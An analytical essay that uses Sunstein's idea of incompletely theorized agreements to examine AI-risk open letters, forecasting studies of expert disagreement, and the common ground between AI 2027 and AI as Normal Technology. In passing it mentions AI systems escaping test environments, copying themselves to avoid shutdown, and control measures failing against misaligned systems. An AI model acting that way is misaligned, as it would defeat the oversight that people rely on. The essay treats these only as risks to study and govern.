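# Agreement without shared reasons: incompletely theorized agreements and strategic ambiguity in AI risk coalitions

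## Three kinds of partial agreement, and four AI risk statements

An incompletely theorized agreement is one whose parties do not share, or do not state, a full account of why they agree, from a general theory down to the concrete case. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in the mid-1990s to explain how law can work in a country whose citizens disagree about justice, liberty and the good life. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and public figures have signed a series of short public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence, even though they disagree about how AI could cause a disaster, how soon it could happen and what anybody should do about it. Whether Sunstein's idea describes these agreements depends on which kind of partial agreement is meant and on the exact wording of the statements.

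### Sunstein's three kinds

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) points out that people want to protect endangered species for quite different reasons. Some think that humans have obligations to species or to nature as such. Others care about the stability of ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant or animal will yield a medicine. A legislature that had to decide which reason is right before it acted might never act, but its members can vote for the same rule without agreeing on why. Sunstein finds the same pattern among people who want the law to protect labour unions from certain kinds of employer coercion. Some value unions as democratic bodies, some think they keep industrial peace, and some think they protect basic rights.

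Sunstein developed the idea in a Harvard Law Review article the following year, and in both places he distinguished three kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse.

In an **agreement on a principle**, people accept a general aim without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. For example, people who know that murder is wrong disagree about abortion, and people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely specified", and they can be very productive. The new constitutions of Eastern Europe contained many abstract provisions whose meaning was bound to cause sharp dispute, and American legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only because they settled for requirements that regulation be "feasible" or "reasonable", or that it provide "a margin of safety". Somebody then has to turn those words into numbers,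 a step called specification. Sunstein notes that this falls to people who never took part in the original agreement.

People can agree on a **mid-level principle** while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and its application to particular cases. They may accept that government must not discriminate by race without sharing a theory of equality or agreeing on whether officials may segregate a prison when racial tension is severe. Similarly, two people may accept that government may restrict speech only when it can show a clear and present danger, one on utilitarian grounds and the other on Kantian ones. Neither can predict from that rule how the other would treat a particular speech by members of the Ku Klux Klan.

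Sunstein defends the kind of partial agreement in which people agree on a particular outcome and modest reasons for it. Judges decide who wins a case on a narrow ground, without settling a theory of liberty or punishment. In his plainest example, people can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to the defendant Jones, without sharing much of a theory of criminal punishment. Outside a courtroom, the outcome is a policy rather than a verdict, so **agreement on measures** is a more convenient name.

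Sunstein says that parties to an agreement on measures almost always give reasons, but they leave out the full-scale theory of the right or the good that would ultimately account for those reasons. He treats "low-level" as a relative term, like "big" or "old", and admits that no formula separates a low-level reason from a high-level one. His lectures open with a quotation from Stephen Breyer about the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for the federal courts. Asked why the commission had relied on past practice instead of rationalizing the whole system, Breyer answered that it couldn't do otherwise, because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He suggested trying to rank every crime by how much punishment it merits, then comparing the list with friends' lists. The commissioners could agree on a table of sentences even though they could not have agreed on a theory of what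 each crime deserves.

In his law review article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) writes that when participants disagree on an abstraction, "they move to a level of greater particularity". He thinks this method suits judges above all, who are numerous and busy and have to go on living with one another.

Sunstein's later writing on courts adds two dimensions. Depth is how far the agreed reasons reach towards a general theory, and width is how many cases the agreement settles. The two vary independently. The speed limit is shallow, because nobody needs a theory of punishment to accept it, and wide, because it covers every driver. A judgment that resolves one dispute on general principles of liberty, and expressly limits itself to that dispute, would be deep and narrow. Agreements on measures are shallow by definition but can have any width. A sweeping statement about an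 enormous subject has hardly any width if it settles no cases.

The closest idea to this in political philosophy is John Rawls's overlapping consensus (*Political Liberalism*, 1993). Rawls wanted to know how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral outlooks. He argued that they could all endorse the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both sincerely accept freedom of conscience, each on their own moral grounds, which makes the agreement more than a truce.

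Sunstein and Rawls both seek social agreement among people with different comprehensive views, and both let the parties keep their own deepest reasons. But Sunstein says in a footnote that the two ideas are "far from the same". He is interested in how people who disagree on general principles can still agree on individual cases, so his judges respond to an impasse by moving to something more specific. As Sunstein reads him, Rawls is more interested in how people who disagree on particulars can agree on abstractions and put that agreement to political use, so his citizens move to something more general. Sunstein grants that this happens too, but doubts that it describes much of what goes on in actual democracies, where people disagree about political principles as well as about the good life, and where many distrust abstractions altogether.

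### What a text can leave open

A reader who complains that a statement is vague may mean that it gives no reasons, that it proposes no definite remedy, or that one of its words means different things to different people. A text can have one of these features without the others, and they may not be defects.

A statement can omit its reasons and still be completely precise about everything else. For example, a speed-limit sign includes no reason for the limit, but drivers know exactly what to do.

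Vagueness about the remedy leaves a gap in the demand itself. When legislators require that regulation be "feasible", everyone who votes for the bill can see that somebody will still have to do the hard part later and decide what is feasible.

A word with two readings is riskier than a vague one. People who sign a vague sentence have postponed a disagreement, but people who sign an ambiguous one may not know they disagree. Each can have a definite policy in mind, and they may not discover that the policies differ until someone writes the rule.

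"Open wording" covers the last two cases, in which the remedy or the meaning of a key word remains unsettled, but not mere silence about reasons. It can result from haste or poor drafting. When a drafter chooses it on purpose so that different audiences can accept the same text, it is strategic ambiguity. An example is a candidate who promises "fair taxes" to shopkeepers and then to nurses, two audiences that may never meet. Constructive ambiguity is the version used in negotiations, where the parties deal with each other directly. They know that they cannot settle some point, so they adopt words that each can read in its own way, which allows the rest of the deal to go ahead.

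Both labels concern intention, so applying them requires evidence about the drafters as well as the text. There is little evidence of this kind for AI statements. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute, which sponsored the 2023 pause letter, had its staff write it in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign. Strategic ambiguity can be aimed at thousands of people who accept or decline a finished text, but those people could hardly have created constructive ambiguity, since they didn't negotiate the wording.

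### The four statements

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is the earliest of the four statements and by far the most detailed. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its letter, dated 22 March, asks every AI lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest language model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists seven things that AI governance should include at a minimum, from new regulators to liability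 for harm caused by AI. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.

It gives many reasons, mostly as questions. Its concerns include machines flooding our information channels with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, the development of nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and the risk of losing control of our civilization. Someone who worried about only one of these could sign in good conscience.

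The phrase in the letter that decides who has to stop, "more powerful than GPT-4", is vague. Nine days after publication, the Future of Life Institute responded to the objection that nobody knew what the phrase meant. It said that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for power, and that a pause could "for example" apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not name. The same page also described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a smaller model with better training can be more capable.

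Ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a text with almost none of this apparatus. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it is for other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* of 30 May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, while the leaders of Meta did not.

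The statement names one harm, extinction, but doesn't say how AI could cause it. Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports an email in which Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described "numerous pathways" to disaster, including engineered bioweapons. The statement includes none of these pathways and names no actor, action or date. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war conveys how much effort the problem deserves, but not which approach to take. The world handles pandemics with surveillance and vaccines and nuclear weapons with treaties and deterrence, and a reader could take either as the model for AI.

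The center kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble, it explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement should help them do so. It also wanted to create "common knowledge", so that the many worried experts would know how many others shared their concern. A news story, techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*, describes the motive more bluntly as avoiding disagreement among the signatories. That is close to the definition of strategic ambiguity, although the statement leaves out a remedy altogether instead of wording one so that people can read it in different ways.

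In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until it had "strong public buy-in". *Statement on Superintelligence*, an entry in the online guide You On AI, aptly calls this a "conditional prohibition". The signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama. A paragraph of context above the demand lists possible harms, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction, without ranking them.

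The statement proposes a definite kind of remedy, a prohibition, but leaves open who would impose it, who would certify the scientific consensus, and how anyone would measure buy-in. It is also ambiguous in the strict sense, because some of its words have two readings. The context paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, sets a lower bar, requiring only that a system outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while Stuart Russell, a signatory, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

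"Development" is just as ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, interpreted it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as barring any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. He argued that, for people who think superintelligence is many years off, such a rule would barely affect AI work in the near future. The policy writer Dean Ball, whose objections Mowshowitz reports, could not see how existing research would proceed under the statement at all. Mowshowitz took "development" to mean the final step to superintelligence, while Ball took it to mean all the work leading there, and the statement's wording allows both readings.

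The most recent statement came from inside the industry. Reuters reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms published it on 28 July 2026, with the support of two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It says society may therefore need "the option to buy time", and asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Pacing" has since become the usual word for deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) advances, without necessarily stopping it.

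The drafters separated building the tools from using them, and requested only the first. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, observed that the signatories are not asking any company to slow down now, and called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". It is also unclear what the tools would be. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, wrote in a comment that he did not know what form they should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. What is to be paced also changes between paragraphs. In the introduction, the signatories lament the lack of tools to pace "frontier-wide progress", but their request concerns only "automated AI development", which could mean something narrower, such as AI systems that design their successors.

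The clearest example of a phrase with two meanings is in the introduction, where the signatories say they want time to "address emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, suspected that ordinary readers would think of present trouble, such as models that escape a test environment and hack another company, while signatories would mean future systems that improve themselves until they displace humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes this criticism and agrees with the diagnosis. He calls the phrase "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks that was the right choice. He is a commentator judging other people's intentions, so his account, though plausible, is weaker evidence than the Center for AI Safety's own explanation of why it kept its sentence short.

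### Which kind each statement is

The table separates what each text settles from what it leaves open. "Mechanism" means the way in which AI would do harm.

| Statement | Mechanism | Timeline | Remedy | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Settled: nothing single; several dangers, unranked. Open: which one matters most | Settled: start at once, for at least six months. Open: when the dangers would arrive | Settled: labs stop a class of training runs, with a government moratorium as fallback. Open: the threshold for "more powerful" and the content of the safety protocols | Agreement on measures, with an unfinished threshold |
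| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Settled: extinction is the harm. Open: every route to it | Open | Settled: high priority. Open: who should do what | Agreement on a principle |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Settled: superintelligence is the source. Open: which of several harms would follow | Settled: no lifting before two conditions hold. Open: when they could hold, and when superintelligence could arrive | Settled: a prohibition. Open: who imposes it, what research it covers, who judges the conditions | Mid-level principle |
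| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Settled: automated research could outrun understanding and control. Open: what would happen then | Settled: automation could be close. Open: when, if ever, to slow down | Settled: US support for an international effort to build tools. Open: which tools, who operates them, what triggers their use | Mid-level principle, with agreement on a first step |

Some of these placements are debatable. Sunstein was writing about judges, who have a case to decide and the power to decide it, while people who sign a petition have neither. The closest a petition comes to a verdict is specifying who should do what. By that test the pause letter is the nearest to an agreement on measures, even though it lacks a threshold and its seven governance items are closer to general aims. *Pacing the Frontier* is the hardest to place. It specifies an actor, the US government, and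 a next step, so anyone who regards building tools as the policy could call it an agreement on measures too. But "support" could mean a small research budget or a treaty negotiation, and the agreed step doesn't settle whether and when to slow down, which is what the signatories disagree about most.

Sunstein defends agreements in which people leave out their deepest reasons, as when judges agree on a verdict without agreeing on a theory. The two shortest statements, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023 and the superintelligence statement, leave out nearly all reasons, but they don't settle anything as specific as a verdict. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that a problem deserves priority, much as people agree that racial equality matters, and each remained free to oppose any particular law meant to address it. The signatories of the superintelligence statement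 agreed on something more specific, a prohibition, but the statement doesn't make clear which laboratory would have to stop doing what. Mowshowitz similarly places the superintelligence statement between the two texts of 2023, as more prescriptive than a bare priority and less prescriptive than a call to pause.

The pause letter makes its demand in a 23-word sentence, one word longer than the whole *Statement on AI Risk*, and that sentence includes an actor, an act, a minimum duration and a class of systems, so length does not explain the difference in specificity. The difference comes from which disagreements the drafters avoided, and whether they became more specific or more general to avoid them. Sunstein's participants become more specific when a theory divides them. The signatories of the short AI statements disagree about particulars as well as theory, and they agreed on something more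 general, a move Sunstein associates with Rawls. In Sunstein's account of agreements on a principle, people who never joined the agreement must then work out the specifics. For the short AI statements, those people are legislators, regulators and company lawyers, most of whom signed none of the statements.

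## The case for agreeing on measures and setting reasons aside

Sunstein recommends agreeing on measures mainly to judges, but most of his reasons apply to any group that must act while its members disagree.

### Why Sunstein would leave theory out

Judges have to decide cases even if they haven't worked out what liberty is, and a court with several members has to reach a result even when they disagree about justice. Few judges have time to build a theory that accounts for every case they will hear, and Sunstein doubts that many would be good at it.

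He also thinks a court shows respect by staying silent about first principles. Every ruling has a loser, and the court can choose how much that person loses. A religious employer who loses because of a statute's wording may win the next case. If the court had ruled that his religion is mistaken about human dignity, he would have lost much more and would have reason to see the court as an enemy. People who must keep living under the same institutions can put up with many small defeats like the first.

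Rules and analogies make such decisions possible in practice. Once a rule exists, officials can apply it without reopening the argument that produced it, and people who dislike the rule can usually still agree on what it requires. Where no rule fits, a judge can compare the new case with settled ones. For example, if the law protects a protester who burns a flag, a judge can ask whether it also protects someone who burns a cross on a neighbour's lawn. The judge may answer that it doesn't, because the cross threatens a particular family. That answer rests on only a modest principle about threats, which people with very different theories of free speech can accept.

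Breyer defended the United States Sentencing Commission's reliance on past practice. Congress created the Commission in 1984, after complaints that federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The statute listed several purposes of punishment, including just deserts, deterrence and rehabilitation, but did not rank them. The commissioners could not agree on a ranking either. Some wanted sentences in proportion to what an offender deserves, and others wanted whatever sentences would best prevent crime. These aims often conflict. For example, a habitual shoplifter deserves little punishment for any one theft, but a long sentence would prevent many thefts.

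So the commissioners analysed data from about 10,000 presentence investigation reports, which probation officers prepare for judges, and estimated the average sentence for each kind of offence and for features such as the use of a weapon. The averages became the starting point for the guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Commissioners who believed in desert could regard the averages as the pooled moral judgement of many judges, and those who believed in deterrence could see them as the product of long experience with criminals, so neither group had to persuade the other.

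The weakness of the method is that averaging old sentences preserves whatever was wrong with them. The commissioners recognized this problem with white-collar crime, which they thought the courts had treated too leniently, and they raised those sentences above the averages. The averages gave them no basis for doing that. They needed a view about what fraud deserves or what deters it, and on this point enough of them happened to share one. One commissioner, Paul Robinson, dissented from the whole package because he thought it had no guiding principle.

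Sunstein accepts that agreement doesn't show that a rule is good. People can agree on something unjust, and stability is no virtue in an unjust legal system. He also accepts that judges sometimes need more theory, for instance when the analogies point both ways or when a line of decisions is inconsistent. American courts once had many precedents that upheld racial segregation, and a judge who reasoned only by comparison with them would have kept upholding it.

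He treats an agreement on measures as one stage in a longer argument, and expects the balance between agreement and theory to shift over time. A complete theory of equality adopted a century ago would have locked in that period's assumptions about women and disabled people. Judges who decided only particular cases left their successors free to consider new facts and claims. After a long run of narrow decisions, people may also recognise a broader principle in them and come to accept it, and some conclusions, such as the wrongness of slavery, become so secure that nobody needs to argue for them again.

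Sunstein thinks large moral theories belong more naturally in democratic politics than in courtrooms, because elected politicians have a better claim to impose them. Legislators and campaigners working on AI therefore have less reason than judges to keep quiet about their deepest commitments. His point about time applies better to AI policy, since a legislature that waits for consensus on the future of AI may find that companies have already made the important decisions.

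### Stix and Maas bring the idea to AI

In 2021 the obvious division in AI policy was between researchers who studied existing harms, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and those who worried about far more capable future systems. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies, each for its own reasons. At the time, Charlotte Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

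Stix and Maas require that the underlying disagreement look intractable and that the parties share a practical problem that needs urgent action. A disagreement counts as intractable if nobody expects a decisive answer soon, or if the parties lack the time and capacity to argue it through. They apply this to scientific uncertainty as well as ethics, which is a significant step beyond Sunstein's standard examples. Those are disputes about values, such as the sentencing commissioners' disagreement over why we punish, which no experiment can settle. When AI will automate research is a question of fact, and people who disagree about it will eventually find out who was right.

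The argument for cooperating rests on three comparisons with other new technologies:

- **Nanotechnology** is the case of failure. In 2003 Eric Drexler, who had predicted machines that build things molecule by molecule, had a public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley, who thought such machines impossible. Popular science media turned the field into a caricature of two irreconcilable camps, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing the technology responsibly.
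- **Recombinant DNA** is a success. Scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards for experiments that moved genes between organisms. Their openness is thought to have given policymakers a firmer basis for discussion.
- **Missile defence** is the other success. During the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists came together to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. They kept to concrete policy goals and cultivated links with officials and with Soviet scientists, which helped prepare the way for the treaty of 1972 that limited such systems.

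These cases are better evidence for unity than for agreement without shared reasons. The opponents of missile defence shared a new theory of nuclear deterrence, and much of their work was persuading officials of it. Asilomar is closer to Sunstein's model, because the participants could agree on laboratory precautions without settling whether humans ought to reshape life at all. Three illustrations also can't show how often divided fields have influenced policy.

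Stix and Maas name four areas where the two groups could cooperate. The clearest is the culture of publishing AI research. One person may want researchers to take more care because criminals could exploit their results, and another because open publication could one day spread very advanced systems. Both can support the same norms of precaution. A rule against opaque tools for influencing citizens would appeal to critics of commercial surveillance and to people who fear that one generation could use AI to fix its values permanently. The other two areas are protecting public debate from AI-generated disinformation and regulating military AI, where activists and lawyers from both groups had already worked together for years.

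They expect four benefits from cooperation. The public would be less confused, and policymakers would hear integrated proposals from one expert community instead of competing demands from several. Cooperation would also help with problems that recur across fields, such as medicine and content moderation. Finally, it would favour rules that work whether or not AI advances further. This last benefit depends most on leaving reasons out, because a rule that two people support on opposite forecasts is less likely to become useless if one forecast proves wrong.

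Stix and Maas's warnings are at least as useful as their proposal. Because the parties never examine where their views diverge, they don't know which future question will split them, and a change in AI could break the agreement without warning. An incompletely theorized agreement is also a stopgap. Two groups that hurry to agree on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a different one. Stix and Maas add that anyone who recommends such an agreement has already judged how urgent the issue is and how hard the disagreement is to resolve, and that others may reasonably reject that judgement.

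The last warning from Stix and Maas is against vague agreements. They count a certification scheme with specified safety tests as a policy, but not the sentence "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". A coalition that settles for such a sentence gets a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because its members have stopped arguing openly about their principles without gaining a policy. Many codes of AI ethics had already drawn this criticism by 2021. Stix and Maas propose tying every incompletely theorized agreement to a concrete and actionable policy goal, a test that the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* would plainly fail.

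### Is the disagreement really intractable?

The two sides would have little need to set their reasons aside if a few weeks of good discussion could bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, ran the most direct test of this in April and May 2023. Its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, describes a project in which people with opposed views worked together to find out why they disagreed.

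The researchers recruited 22 participants, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events across many subjects, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

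The main question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

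Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Their expectations for the near future explain little of it. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

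The two groups differed in something closer to temperament, or at least in their habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

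This is good evidence that the disagreement was hard to resolve in two months, though the group was small and chosen because its members disagreed. The result may also reflect adversarial collaboration as much as AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

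Events seem to have moved people more than argument did. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the short-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts for three tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models actually reached, and the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%.

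The institute now surveys a larger panel of experts and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so many of them did not hold firm positions.

By the spring of 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the panel gave almost the same answers about AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 since the previous summer, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a competitive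 cost. The experts' median date for it was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

The surveys suggest that the disagreement about facts is intractable mainly in the short run, so an agreement that rests on that disagreement ought to have a review date. They don't show that the quarrel of 2023 is over. An accident that kills 50 people is very different from the end of humanity, and the panel's experts are a broad group, whereas the 2023 project recruited people because of their concern.

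In a footnote, Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptical participant who saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". If most people felt that way, the two camps could leave their probabilities out of policy altogether.

The argument works only for some measures. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Someone who puts that risk at 20% expects the measure to lower it by two percentage points, while someone who puts it at 0.12% expects a reduction of about one hundredth of a point, roughly 170 times less. Both can still support the measure if it has few drawbacks or other benefits. If it would delay a valuable technology by several years, the difference between their forecasts may determine whether each of them supports it. The sceptic in the footnote was also speaking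 of a 1% risk, about eight times the median sceptic's final estimate.

### An attempt at common ground

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and opposing accounts of where AI was going. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November the two groups jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

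It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. These authors therefore negotiated their wording, unlike the signatories of the public AI statements.

Five of the eleven points are mainly forecasts. The authors agree, for instance, that AI systems will probably soon match expert humans on most existing benchmarks, but may still fail in 2029 at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight. They also agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Even the *AI as Normal Technology* side accepts that the results would not be normal if such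 systems arrived within a decade. So part of this agreement is fully reasoned, because the two sides share premises as well as conclusions about the next few years.

The remaining six points mostly concern policy, and on these Kapoor and colleagues follow Sunstein's method closely, although they don't use his term. They look for actions that make sense "in any possible future world". Transparency is the best example. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly want outsiders to have warning of it, while people who doubt this still want to know about safety incidents and the rules companies try to build into their models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore agree that the law should require frontier AI developers to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection.

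Those measures specify who should do what, which makes them much more concrete than the ethical slogans that worried Stix and Maas, but they still lack the detail of a statute. They set no threshold for which developers count as frontier developers, and they don't specify who would appoint the auditors or what would happen to a company whose system failed an audit. Other points are vaguer. Governments should build the technical capacity to follow the industry and be "on the lookout" for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret, but a legislator could support both recommendations and have very little idea what to fund.

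The heading of the point about critical systems bars AIs from making important decisions or controlling critical systems, but the paragraph below it applies only to current AIs. A footnote adds that the *AI 2027* team can imagine handing important responsibilities to AI systems once somebody has rigorously shown that they are safe. The parties agree on a prohibition for now but have not agreed on how it would end.

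The co-authors mark some of the places where their agreement runs out, which partly answers the worry that such agreements break at unknown points. Both sides think that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not pursue the goals its developers intended, and that society needs means of control that work even then. The side that wrote *AI 2027* expects those means to fail against systems much more capable than humans, while the other side has more faith in them. The two sides expect their agreement to end at strong AGI, for which the three people who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Those dates leave time to pass a transparency law but possibly not much time to learn from it.

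The agreement also leaves both sides free to keep arguing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects six of the other camp's theses, including the claims that control without alignment is enough and that society shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't yet immediate. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from the opposing side, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint text doesn't need one, because it doesn't require either side to compromise on its forecast. Its authors were also trying to resolve the disagreement they had set aside, by working together on metrics that could show early which of the two futures is arriving.

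The joint text contains no proposal to pause or slow AI development. If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, a long delay would give up years of benefits for little extra safety, whereas disclosure and audits may be far too little if *AI 2027* is right. The two sides can agree on transparency because it is a fairly small burden and useful on either view, but they could hardly agree on a slowdown without first settling much of their argument about the future.

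## The case for leaving the demand itself open

Sunstein's judges decide who wins without spelling out a theory. Supporters of open wording would postpone that decision too, because they think people who disagree about the remedy can gain something by signing the same text now and working out the remedy later. Sunstein's defence doesn't cover this, since the benefits he describes come from settling a concrete case, and Stix and Maas warn against vague agreements outright. Better arguments come from diplomacy and from research on organisations and policy coalitions.

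### One text with several readings

In the early 1980s most people who taught or studied communication in organisations recommended clarity. Eric Eisenberg (1984), in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication*, replied that people in organisations don't normally practise clarity and shouldn't be judged by it. They have several goals at once, which often conflict, and they can communicate effectively without being as clear as possible. One benefit of ambiguity is "unified diversity", in which members keep their different views and still support the same words. For example, a university may promise "excellence", which its chemists take to mean research and its tutors take to mean teaching, and the two groups can work side by side for years. Promising to rank research above teaching would start a quarrel that the university might otherwise avoid.

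Eisenberg also thought that ambiguity makes change easier, presumably because people can change what they do without disowning words they have endorsed. His last point is that ambiguity strengthens whatever an audience already thinks of the speaker and protects people in privileged positions. Listeners who trust the speaker fill the gaps charitably, while others fill them with suspicion. *Pacing the Frontier* met both reactions. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed simply because he agrees with the statement, and complained that some people see a plot for regulatory capture, or product hype, behind any call for AI safety measures. Ambiguity also protects executives, because it is hard to show that someone broke a promise that was never definite. Anyone who uses Eisenberg's work to defend AI statements has to count this protection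 as a drawback.

Later researchers have disagreed about whether ambiguity helps groups to act. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast two literatures. In one, people struggle to agree because their aims differ and often go unstated. The other treats ambiguity about goals as a resource for speakers. The signatories of a petition also have no equivalent of a university's managers, who can settle the quarrel over teaching and research when it finally matters.

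Sociologists call a similar idea "multivocality". John Padgett and Christopher Ansell developed it in a 1993 study of Cosimo de' Medici, who dominated fifteenth-century Florence. People could interpret a single action of his coherently from several perspectives at once, which kept his options open while his rivals tried to narrow them. *Tackling Grand Challenges Pragmatically* (Ferraro, Etzion and Gehman, 2015) applies the idea to problems such as climate change and poverty. It argues that a multivocal text lets audiences with different standards keep their own interpretations and promotes coordination "without requiring explicit consensus".

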